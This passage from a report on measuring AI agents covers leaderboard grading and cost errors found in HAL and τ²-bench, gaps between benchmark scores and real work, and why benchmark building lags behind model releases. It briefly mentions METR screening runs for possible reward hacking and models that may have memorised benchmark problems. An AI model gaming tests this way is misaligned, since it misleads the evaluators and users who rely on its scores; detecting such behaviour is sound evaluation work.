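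The advantage disappeared on METR's revised task suite, where o3's horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. The drop from 94 to 78 minutes on the old tasks equals about five weeks of progress at METR's 131-day doubling time. That matters little for the long-run trend, but it could reverse the ranking of two models released a month apart.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*AI Agents That Matter* also explained why published results were hard to reproduce. Grading scripts were written as if all agents worked the same way. Researchers adapted tests meant for chatbots, each in their own way. High costs discouraged repeat runs, agent developers' own grading code contained bugs, and environments had hidden quirks. In WebArena, for example, one site limited how often an agent could post, so posting tasks were more likely to fail when testers ran them one after another.

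Much of the same Princeton team then built shared testing software called the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues describe in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (ICLR 2026). A scaffold only has to provide one function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL runs the scaffold on hundreds of virtual machines at once, records every model call, adds up the cost and grades the result. The researchers completed 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run.

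Scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks scored higher than a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

Kapoor and colleagues also varied reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model may think before it acts. Higher effort produced an equal or lower score in 21 of 36 comparisons, which they call surprising. This result doesn't show that extra thinking lowers scores. If effort made no difference, chance alone would produce an equal or lower score in at least half of the comparisons, and HAL ran most combinations only once.

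The researchers found problems in the logs that weren't visible in the scores. On three benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. On a test of web research, the benchmark's instructions were to return nothing if agents couldn't find an answer, while the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation, which the grader treated as a wrong answer. The researchers also found that a scaffold from τ-bench's official repository included test tasks among its worked examples, so they discarded its results, which had cost $1,000.

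Later results on CORE-Bench Hard show how much a scaffold and a grader can understate a model's ability. The website of Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in a scaffold built on Claude Code than in the specialised one. The automatic grader gave it 77.8%, which rose to 95.5% after people corrected grading errors, and the team declared the benchmark solved. HAL has since paused adding new models.

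### When half the runs are never graded

HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for the benchmark, and HAL's own Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. This could mean that general-purpose agents are much less accurate.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grader, which runs only when a conversation formally ends. That happens when the agent hands the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist usually sent one closing message and exited, and the simulated customer rarely answered with the signal. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's, and the software recorded ungraded runs as failures.

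Liu replayed Generalist's saved actions and graded the missing runs by the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require reading the database, which an agent that does nothing can also pass. The extra passes are therefore weak evidence of skill, though the comparison is fair because Tool-Calling gets the same credit. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist rose from 28% to 33%, and each of the 23 newly passing runs contained the required change.

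Generalist scored lower with seven of the nine models, mostly by three points or less. Its large leads with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the overall result even.

Liu found two more errors in HAL, the first of which affected reported costs. When one piece of software called a model through another, HAL logged both calls and added their costs together. This doubled the reported cost of 70 of 134 full benchmark runs and left 46 correct. The leaderboard listed one test of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, when it had cost $74.99. Because the error doubled only some of the costs, it distorted comparisons of which agents were cheapest.

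The other error mixed the grader's actions into the agent's trajectories. To work out the correct final database, the grader runs the reference solution in the same environment the agent used, and the environment adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. The grader's actions appear in 68% of HAL's 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of the records, the agent used no tools, but the complete correct solution is still listed. Anyone who studies these records or trains a model on them is partly learning how the grader behaves.

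The last set of problems came from τ²-bench, whose software can regrade old trajectories when the grader changes. Liu tested three such changes:

- In the banking tasks, the maintainers corrected the grader and warned that old and new scores weren't comparable. The correction moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- In the airline tasks, the maintainers changed the criteria for 14 of 50 tasks without such a warning. Regrading 800 runs changed 77 verdicts, some in each direction, and moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points.
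- In the telecom tasks, the software checked for one agent name to decide whether a file came from a mode in which the agent works alone. Four files used a closely related name, so the software rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Replayed actions that needed those tools then failed. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the software printed them with warnings about individual actions but no error.

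Liu reported the HAL errors in September 2026. Within five weeks the maintainers had reproduced all three and added notices to the leaderboard, one of which describes Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound. They haven't corrected the archived files. By 3 November the maintainers of τ²-bench had not replied, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom fault was still waiting for approval.

Liu proposes five checks, most of which need only a few lines of code:

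- State what share of runs reached the grader. "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have warned readers at once.
- Count each model call once, and publish the ratio between the total of all logged calls and the total without duplicates. A ratio of exactly two indicates double counting.
- Label every recorded action as the work of the agent, the simulated customer or the grader.
- Name the version of the grader and tasks behind each score. After regrading, publish the verdicts that changed, and stop with an error if too many replayed actions fail.
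- Put a list of known errors inside the archive, because people who have already downloaded it won't see a notice on a website.

Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards, since many combine the same kinds of software, but this is an inference from two projects rather than a survey. Auditors also make mistakes. Liu's first count missed 73 Generalist runs that the grader had scored, because the grader's actions were in the middle of those records instead of at the end.

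### Rerunning, rebuilding and regrading

Researchers can check a published score in three ways, which detect different problems.

| Check | What the tester does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Repeats the test with the same code and settings | Luck, or a model or website that has changed | Errors in the code, which the rerun repeats |
| Rebuild | Tests the same model with a new scaffold or new testing software | Results that depend on the original setup | Which part of the setup made the difference |
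| Regrade | Applies a grader to saved trajectories | Errors or changes in the grader | How the agent would do on another attempt |

*AI Agents That Matter* uses a common definition of reproducibility: the code and data released with a paper should be enough to obtain its results again. HAL's airline scores could have met that standard and still been wrong, because a rerun would also have skipped grading for the same kind of run. Liu found the error by regrading, without running an agent or paying for any model calls.

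Regrading can't replace a rerun when the task itself has changed, because an agent with different instructions or more memory might have acted differently. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now reflect this distinction. If the first number changes, testers must run their agents again. If the second changes, they can regrade saved runs, and if only the third changes, old scores still stand.

Regrading is also possible only if someone kept the trajectories. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for testing and training agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the score, and many dropped such runs without showing how many. They also regraded saved outputs under different reporting rules. On MLE-Bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3%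 under another. They propose publishing each run's full record together with the rule used to score it.

### What stops others from repeating a test

Models can become unavailable or change. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the revised suite, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. It ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks just before they became unavailable. Hosting services can also change which model they run without the change appearing in a tester's code. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI had switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version under the same name. Another service, OpenRouter, could send one request to a copy of a model that used 4-bit numbers and the next to a copy that used 8-bit numbers.

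Changes in outside software can also break a test. Snorkel AI reports that Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, some because external software had changed since the designers built the test. Freezing a copy of everything the test uses avoids this problem, but old software may not work with new models. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed an option that many scaffolds relied on, so developers had to alter their scaffolds before testing the models.

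Outsiders can't check scores from test sets that are kept private to stop agents from looking up the answers. HAL used the public questions from the GAIA and AssistantBench benchmarks, while the official leaderboards use private ones, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Testing can also be too expensive. The HAL team didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because it would have cost about $20,000.

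Missing information is the most avoidable obstacle. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models with tables of benchmark scores. In the newsletter article *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the tables and found large differences in the scores reported for the same models.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
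| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

On AutomationBench, Google's and Anthropic's scores for the same model differ by 23 to 27 points, while the two models are 4 to 7 points apart within each company's table. Marie suspects the gap between the companies comes from differences in the benchmark version, scaffold, tools, budget or scoring. Both companies list 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, but Google copied that number from Anthropic, so the match doesn't confirm the score.

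Companies can legitimately copy rivals' published scores, and they sometimes say that they do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, an evaluation document, states that scores for other companies' models come from those companies unless otherwise noted. This can be fairer than testing a rival's model in a scaffold that doesn't suit it. But Marie points out that a company may tune the setup for its own new model and then compare the result with older scores that rivals obtained at lower effort. Effort settings with the same name may not match either. HAL's "high" setting gave Claude models 4,096 tokens for reasoning, while OpenAI doesn't disclose what its own "high" setting means.

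### One scaffold for every model, or the best one for each?

Testing every model in the same scaffold makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. It also stops a developer from tuning the setup far more for its own model than for a rival's. Such comparisons were rare before HAL. Only two of its nine benchmarks already had results for four or more of the same models in one scaffold.

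But a common scaffold isn't necessarily neutral. In HAL's web-browsing tests, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so using either for all models would have favoured one company. Training can make this worse. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on one scaffold's trajectories lost up to 29 points in another. A standard scaffold can also make a benchmark look far from solved when a model in a better scaffold can nearly solve it, as happened with CORE-Bench Hard.

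The right setup depends on what the tester wants to know. A company choosing an agent will use the model and scaffold together, so it should test and price them together. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page reports scores by combination for this reason, and *The Open Agent Leaderboard* compares whole systems on quality and cost. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do, for instance to judge whether it is dangerous, should look for its best scaffold and give it a generous budget. For comparing models, several common scaffolds are better than one, as Liu and Han's results on the 45 hardest repair tasks show. The table gives the average number of tasks solved per run.

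| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is well ahead in every scaffold, but HY4-Preview beats DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in mini-SWE-agent, loses to it in OpenCode and ties with it in Claude Code. Luck may account for part of the differences between these two models, since there were 45 tasks and each model had only two runs per scaffold. Still, a tester who used only one scaffold could have found either of the two better.

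## Do benchmark scores predict success at real work?

Benchmark scores usually overestimate how often an agent will succeed at real work of the same kind. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. OpenAI's agents do worse on tasks from the company's own researchers than on METR's original tasks. Researchers still dispute the size of the gap because real work differs from a benchmark in several ways at once.

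### What benchmark tasks leave out

**Construct validity** is how well a test measures the ability people use it to measure. A benchmark with a sound grader and hundreds of repeated runs can still have low construct validity if its tasks require only some of the abilities the job requires.

Suppose a company's billing program charges some customers twice. A benchmark version of this problem would include a clear description of the fault, a copy of the code and hidden tests. An employee might start with only a one-line complaint from a salesperson. They would have to ask which customers were affected, discover that the accounts team had built a spreadsheet around the faulty totals, and get a reviewer to approve the fix. A fix that broke the spreadsheet would still pass the benchmark's tests.

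Benchmark designers have good reasons for leaving these things out. METR writes complete instructions so that agents and people can be compared fairly. It also runs each model about 1,000 times, and having experts grade that many runs would be slow and expensive.

Some of the omissions make a task harder. A benchmark's complete instructions help an agent, but the agent usually starts with no knowledge of the project and has nobody to ask. A benchmark can therefore be easier than a job in some ways and harder in others, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which matter more.

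### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

In 2025, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but none of its patches was ready to merge into the project's official code. Common problems included missing tests, formatting errors and poor code quality. The sample was small and the model is now old.

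A larger study by METR (2026) used patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder. They would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. LeadDev reports that this share ranged from half to two thirds, depending on the model.

Maintainers also disagree with one another and sometimes reject good work, so METR had them review human-written repairs for comparison. Suppose they accepted 70% of the human repairs and 35% of the agents' patches. Dividing 35% by 70% gives 50%, which is a fairer measure of the agents' work than 35%. METR's estimate of roughly half already includes this kind of adjustment.

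According to daily.dev's summary, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to fix the main problem. The tests never covered code quality, but the other two problems mean that the code didn't work properly, so better tests could in principle have caught them.

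The study also found weaker evidence that agents were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standards than by the benchmark's. If so, the benchmark overstated progress as well as ability. But the study covered only three projects and four reviewers, so its findings may not apply to software in general, and its newest agents are now about a year old.

### Freelance projects judged against professional work

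The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index come closer to a real job. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 of them in 2025, including architectural drawings, video editing, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29 hours because some took much longer.

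The agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version of the work. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The score is the share of projects that meet this standard. There is no partial credit, so an animation with one missing scene fails if a client would reject it.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Claude Fable 5.2's 20-point lead is nearly five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be the result of a lucky choice of projects.

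These scores are far lower than METR's time horizons might suggest. GPT-6 Astra can finish METR tasks that take a person about a working week. With the slope used in the earlier examples, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 78% of METR tasks that take a person 11.5 hours. On freelance projects with a median length of 11.5 hours, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 21% of the time.

The difference has at least two possible causes. METR's tasks are technical, while many freelance projects require an agent to judge how something looks or sounds. The freelance projects also have human judges instead of a grading program. Comparing the two overall scores isn't enough to separate these effects. A study could separate them by having clients judge agents' work on METR's software tasks.

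Even the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) excludes work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. A score of 41.3% therefore means that the agent matched a professional on 41.3% of projects that had a complete brief and a deliverable evaluators could inspect, not that it could do 41.3% of all remote work.

### What OpenAI and Google found inside their companies

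AI companies can also measure how often agents succeed at the work their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described a method that uses another AI agent to group researchers' sessions by how long a person would probably need for the task. That agent then looks for evidence of how each task turned out, and the analysis leaves out sessions where the outcome is uncertain.

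Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents often needed help. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. The success rate depends heavily on whether such tasks count as successes. If agents complete 70% of tasks but need help with half of those, they complete 35% on their own.

OpenAI changed its method for a second report in November, *The jagged frontier*, and gave success rates for coding agents working without human intervention. EconoTimes reported these rates in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

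| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

At OpenAI, agents' success depended more on the type of work than on whether a task took three hours or six. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

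The rise since March may not be entirely due to better agents. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Success rates would rise even with the same model if researchers learned which jobs agents handle well, but would understate the models' improvement if researchers started delegating harder jobs.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant speedup from agents in the company's AI research as a whole. Agents have automated some parts of the work, but Decrypt reported in October that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

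Anthropic uses a third measure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Its 26% and OpenAI's 46% can't show which company's agents are better, because Anthropic measures the share of all its research work that Claude leads, while OpenAI measures success on the tasks people chose to delegate.

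### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly mislead forecasters. At 80% success, the benchmark time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

The benchmark horizons in this comparison are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, rather than METR measurements. The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios use horizons extrapolated for models that match those in the companies' data. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

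If the 33-fold ratio uses the same 12 minutes, the matched benchmark horizon is 6.6 hours. Comparing OpenAI's data with the best model anywhere, instead of with a matching model, would then make the gap four times as large. The matched ratio is the better test of whether benchmarks predict real work because it comes closer to comparing a model with itself.

The internal horizon of 12 minutes is plausible. OpenAI's two success rates for October are enough for a rough fit of METR's curve if every task in a group is assigned the geometric midpoint of that group's range of lengths (2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other). The same calculation for March shows how the result has changed.

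| Rough estimate from OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. But both 80% horizons here are well below two hours, the length of the shortest task in the data, so they depend heavily on the slope of the curve. If agents had succeeded at 31% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the estimated 80% horizon would have doubled to 32 minutes. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would give a much more reliable estimate.

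The same problem affects Naam's claim that the gap is widening. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's data predict. In the rough estimates above, the 80% horizon barely changed between March and October, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. It doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. Large gains on long tasks flattened the curve and held down the 80% horizon, as in the earlier example.

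The two kinds of horizon also measure different things:

| | Extrapolated METR horizon | OpenAI's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained technical problems | Whatever researchers delegate |
| Human time | For a skilled person new to the project | An estimate for a person doing the task |
| Success | A program's verdict | An AI classifier's verdict, without uncertain cases |
| Instructions | Complete | As clear as the researcher made them |
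| Help during the run | None | Any intervention rules out an unaided success |

Background knowledge could account for much of the 33-fold ratio. In its original 2025 study, METR found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix a few problems in METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the project, a task that takes them 12 minutes could take a METR contractor 1 to 3.6 hours. That would leave a gap of about 2 to 7 times. OpenAI's estimates may instead describe someone without that knowledge, and then this adjustment would be too large.

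Other errors in human times are probably smaller. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for unusually fast or slow contractors would reduce a 33-fold ratio to 14-fold, so it couldn't explain the whole gap.

Some of the tasks researchers delegate may also be impossible, an objection Naam lists among the responses to the post. For example, a researcher may ask an agent to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. If 10% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent cannot exceed 80%. Impossible tasks affect an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon.

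Benchmarks also tend to use tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which Naam describes as a form of selection bias. This part of the argument is well supported. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, OpenAI found that its own models do worse on employees' tasks than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that an agent's benchmark horizon is too long to forecast unaided success inside a company, but it doesn't establish 33 as a conversion factor. A fairer test would run the same agent on a random sample of delegated tasks, with the files as they were when each task began, using both the researcher's original request and complete instructions. People who know the project and people who don't could then attempt the same tasks. This would show how much of the gap comes from vague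 requests and how much from differences in how long the tasks take people.

### Work without a clear right answer

Many important jobs have no test for an agent to pass. A researcher has to choose a question worth studying, and a manager has to decide which of two reasonable plans to follow. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026. Models had also fallen short when METR asked them to design new evaluations.

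Scoring arguments tests judgement more directly than writing code does, but a model's results should be compared with how often people agree with each other. If two trained readers agree on the stronger of two arguments 75% of the time, a model that agrees with them 70% of the time is close to human performance, even though 70% would be a poor score on a test with definite answers. The task also measures only one kind of judgement, so an agent could score philosophical arguments badly and still be good at choosing which experiment to run next.

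In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents carry out whole research projects on two questions whose human-written answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

The original researchers were well placed to notice a weak experiment or an unjustified conclusion, which a test of whether the code runs would miss. They might also have been harder to convince if an approach differed from their own. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, since an agent that produced acceptable research half the time would fail on both 25% of the time. The study is more useful as evidence that competent engineering doesn't guarantee good research.

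OpenAI's researchers described a similar weakness in interviews for the company's November report, criticising agents' judgement and complaining about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training.

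In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and is easier to use when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI found that the speedup in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this is possible, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

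However, agents have improved quickly at some work that only people can judge. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which includes freelance projects such as architectural drawings, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. These projects begin with a brief that says what the client wants, whereas the hardest part of research is often deciding what to attempt. The gap may depend less on whether a program can grade the result than on whether someone has already defined the goal.

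Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Even if an agent can already do the tasks, a company may take months to change who approves work or who is responsible for mistakes, and a benchmark score can't predict how long that will take.

### How scores can understate what agents can do

An agent can also score low because of how it was tested. The earlier results on CORE-Bench Hard showed how much a better scaffold and corrected grading can raise a score, and a small budget can end a run that would have succeeded. A company that gives its agent better tools and more time than the testers did may get better results than the benchmark score suggests.

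Agents on a benchmark also usually get no feedback from a reviewer, whereas a human developer whose patch is rejected reads the comments and tries again. For this reason, METR does not treat the maintainers' rejections as evidence of a fundamental limit on agents' ability. Suppose maintainers accept half of an agent's passing patches at first, and their comments let it fix 60% of the rest. They would then accept 80% in total, but would have to review half of the patches twice.

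OpenAI points out that people wrote SWE-bench's original bug reports and repairs as part of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. An agent can't take part in those exchanges, which is one reason for the hidden requirements described earlier. The maintainers' study measured how often passing patches were unacceptable, but not how many acceptable patches the tests had rejected, so the 24-point drop isn't a complete correction to the benchmark.

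An agent can also be useful at success rates that look low. Suppose a task would take a researcher t hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes r hours. The agent succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the researcher does the whole task. The expected time is then

r + (1 − p) × t

This is less than t whenever r is less than p × t. With OpenAI's 46% success rate, handing over a three-hour task saves time if writing the request and checking the result take less than 83 minutes. With the 35% rate, the limit for a six-hour task is 126 minutes. The calculation assumes that the researcher can recognise a failure and gets nothing useful from it. Undetected mistakes would reduce the benefit, while a partly finished result would increase it.

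OpenAI's researchers seem to value agents highly. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to leading agents. By October, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices. The trade was hypothetical, neither figure measures output, and OpenAI's own prices and enthusiasm may influence both. Still, researchers probably wouldn't value agents this highly if they could usefully delegate only tasks of 12 minutes or less.

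## Why has agent building outpaced the science of measuring agents?

Anthropic releases a new version of its leading model every two or three months, while METR's task suite has gone about ten months between major updates. Testing one model takes only a week or two. Creating long tasks and timing people on them is slower, and it takes longer and costs more as agents improve. Companies also have more to gain from publishing a high score than from finding faults in the test behind it.

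### What one evaluation takes

Before METR can measure a model's time horizon, its staff have to get the model working. For an unreleased model, they set up access controls and learn how the company's interface behaves. For an open model, they look for a hosting service that runs it correctly and keeps no data, because some of the tasks are private. They then try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They start the main test of about 1,000 runs, six for each task, only after this work is done.

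Those runs should take about a day. In practice, the testing software breaks or a task needs repair, and METR has to restart some runs. Language models and keyword searches then flag possible reward hacking, staff flag more runs by hand, and several reviewers check the flagged runs before METR calculates a horizon. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

Between 3 February and 8 May 2026, METR added or updated results for eight models, an average of one every 12 days. It still hadn't measured several recent models, and says it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited.

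Timing people on a task can cost more than running agents on it. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, journalist Lee (2026) calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. At METR's usual four attempts per task, thirty such tasks would cost $960,000, or $32,000 each, even if nobody failed. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to quit their jobs to spend several weeks on one task.

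Agent runs cost less than timing humans, though the cost of long runs adds up. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent less than $2 a run, mostly for older models on shorter tasks. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the 21.6 billion tokens that Claude Sonnet 5 used on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would cost $21,600, which is still less than the cost of timing four people on a single 160-hour task. Developers' budgets are much larger. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, enough to pay for 48 hours of human timing at METR's minimum rate.

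Measuring people without AI is also becoming harder. In February 2026, METR redesigned its study of how AI affects software developers' productivity because wider use of AI was causing selection effects. For example, if the developers who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, a study that requires them to will miss them and underestimate the benefit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes.

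### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Benchmarks now lose their value within months. The table compares three agent benchmarks with MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to law. The dates come from *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Lee, METR and Ganhotra, 2026).

| Benchmark | Start | End | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Published in 2020 | Leading models cluster between 88% and 93% from 2024 | About 4 years |
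| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI releases it in August 2024 | OpenAI abandons it in February 2026 | 18 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI recommends it in February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws the recommendation in July 2026 | 5 months |
| METR's revised suite | METR releases it in January 2026 | METR warns in May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable | Just over 3 months |

These lifetimes aren't strictly comparable. MMLU scores neared their practical limit, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. SWE-Bench Pro failed mainly because of broken tasks, and METR's suite still worked for weaker models. Each end date is also when someone announced a problem, which may be long after it began.

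Even so, the agent benchmarks lasted only a few model releases. On 9 June, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5. It published one for Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later (METR, 2026), and Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after that. SWE-Bench Pro was OpenAI's recommended test for five months, or about two such intervals.

METR released its first suite in March 2025, a revision in January 2026 and the latest version in November 2026, at ten-month intervals. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about sevenfold in ten months. Successors to an agent with a 40-hour horizon now would reach about 270 hours after another ten months, and METR would need even longer tasks to find where they fail. A person working 40 hours a week would take nearly seven weeks to finish one 270-hour task, and agents' horizons would grow by about another third in that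 time.

The January revision took less time to produce than a new suite would have. According to METR, the added tasks came from its existing HCAST collection and had passed quality checks too late for the first version. In March, Cotra doubted that colleagues could create enough similar software tasks to measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year. METR added much longer tasks by November, but most of their human completion times were estimates.

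When a suite has few hard tasks, each one has a large effect on the result. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

### What companies gain from high scores

A benchmark score can help sell a model. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Few buyers have time to look into how the tests work. An engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation may reorganise a team around the agent without learning that OpenAI no longer endorses the test.

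Companies sometimes disclose such issues in small print but still publish the scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score to note that companies had found evidence of memorisation. Anthropic published Claude Opus 4.7's scores on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual with a footnote saying that screening had flagged some of the problems as possibly memorised.

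AI developers also publish results from internal tests that nobody outside can check. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for rivals' models and no details of the tasks. Without the number of tasks, readers can't tell whether chance could explain the 4.6-point gain. If there were 100 tasks and each model attempted each task once, the difference would have a standard error of 4.4 points by Wang's rule of thumb, so the gain could easily be luck. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the gain would probably be real.

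A company that audits a shared benchmark pays the whole cost, but its competitors also benefit. If it then reports a lower, corrected score and they don't correct theirs, its model looks worse by comparison. OpenAI still audited both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and published the results. But it gave up little by abandoning SWE-bench Verified, because top scores had nearly stopped rising. Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI didn't release its verdicts on individual tasks, so other testers can't use them to correct old scores.

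There is less evidence about what academic researchers gain from checking benchmarks. They can publish this work: conferences have accepted papers on agent reliability and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, has accepted Ganhotra's article. But the designers of a popular new benchmark are cited each time someone reports a score on it, while a successful audit gives people a reason to stop using the benchmark. Researchers who want citations may therefore prefer to build another test.

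### What the proposed reforms would fix

Most of the proposed reforms solve one problem each, and some conflict with one another.

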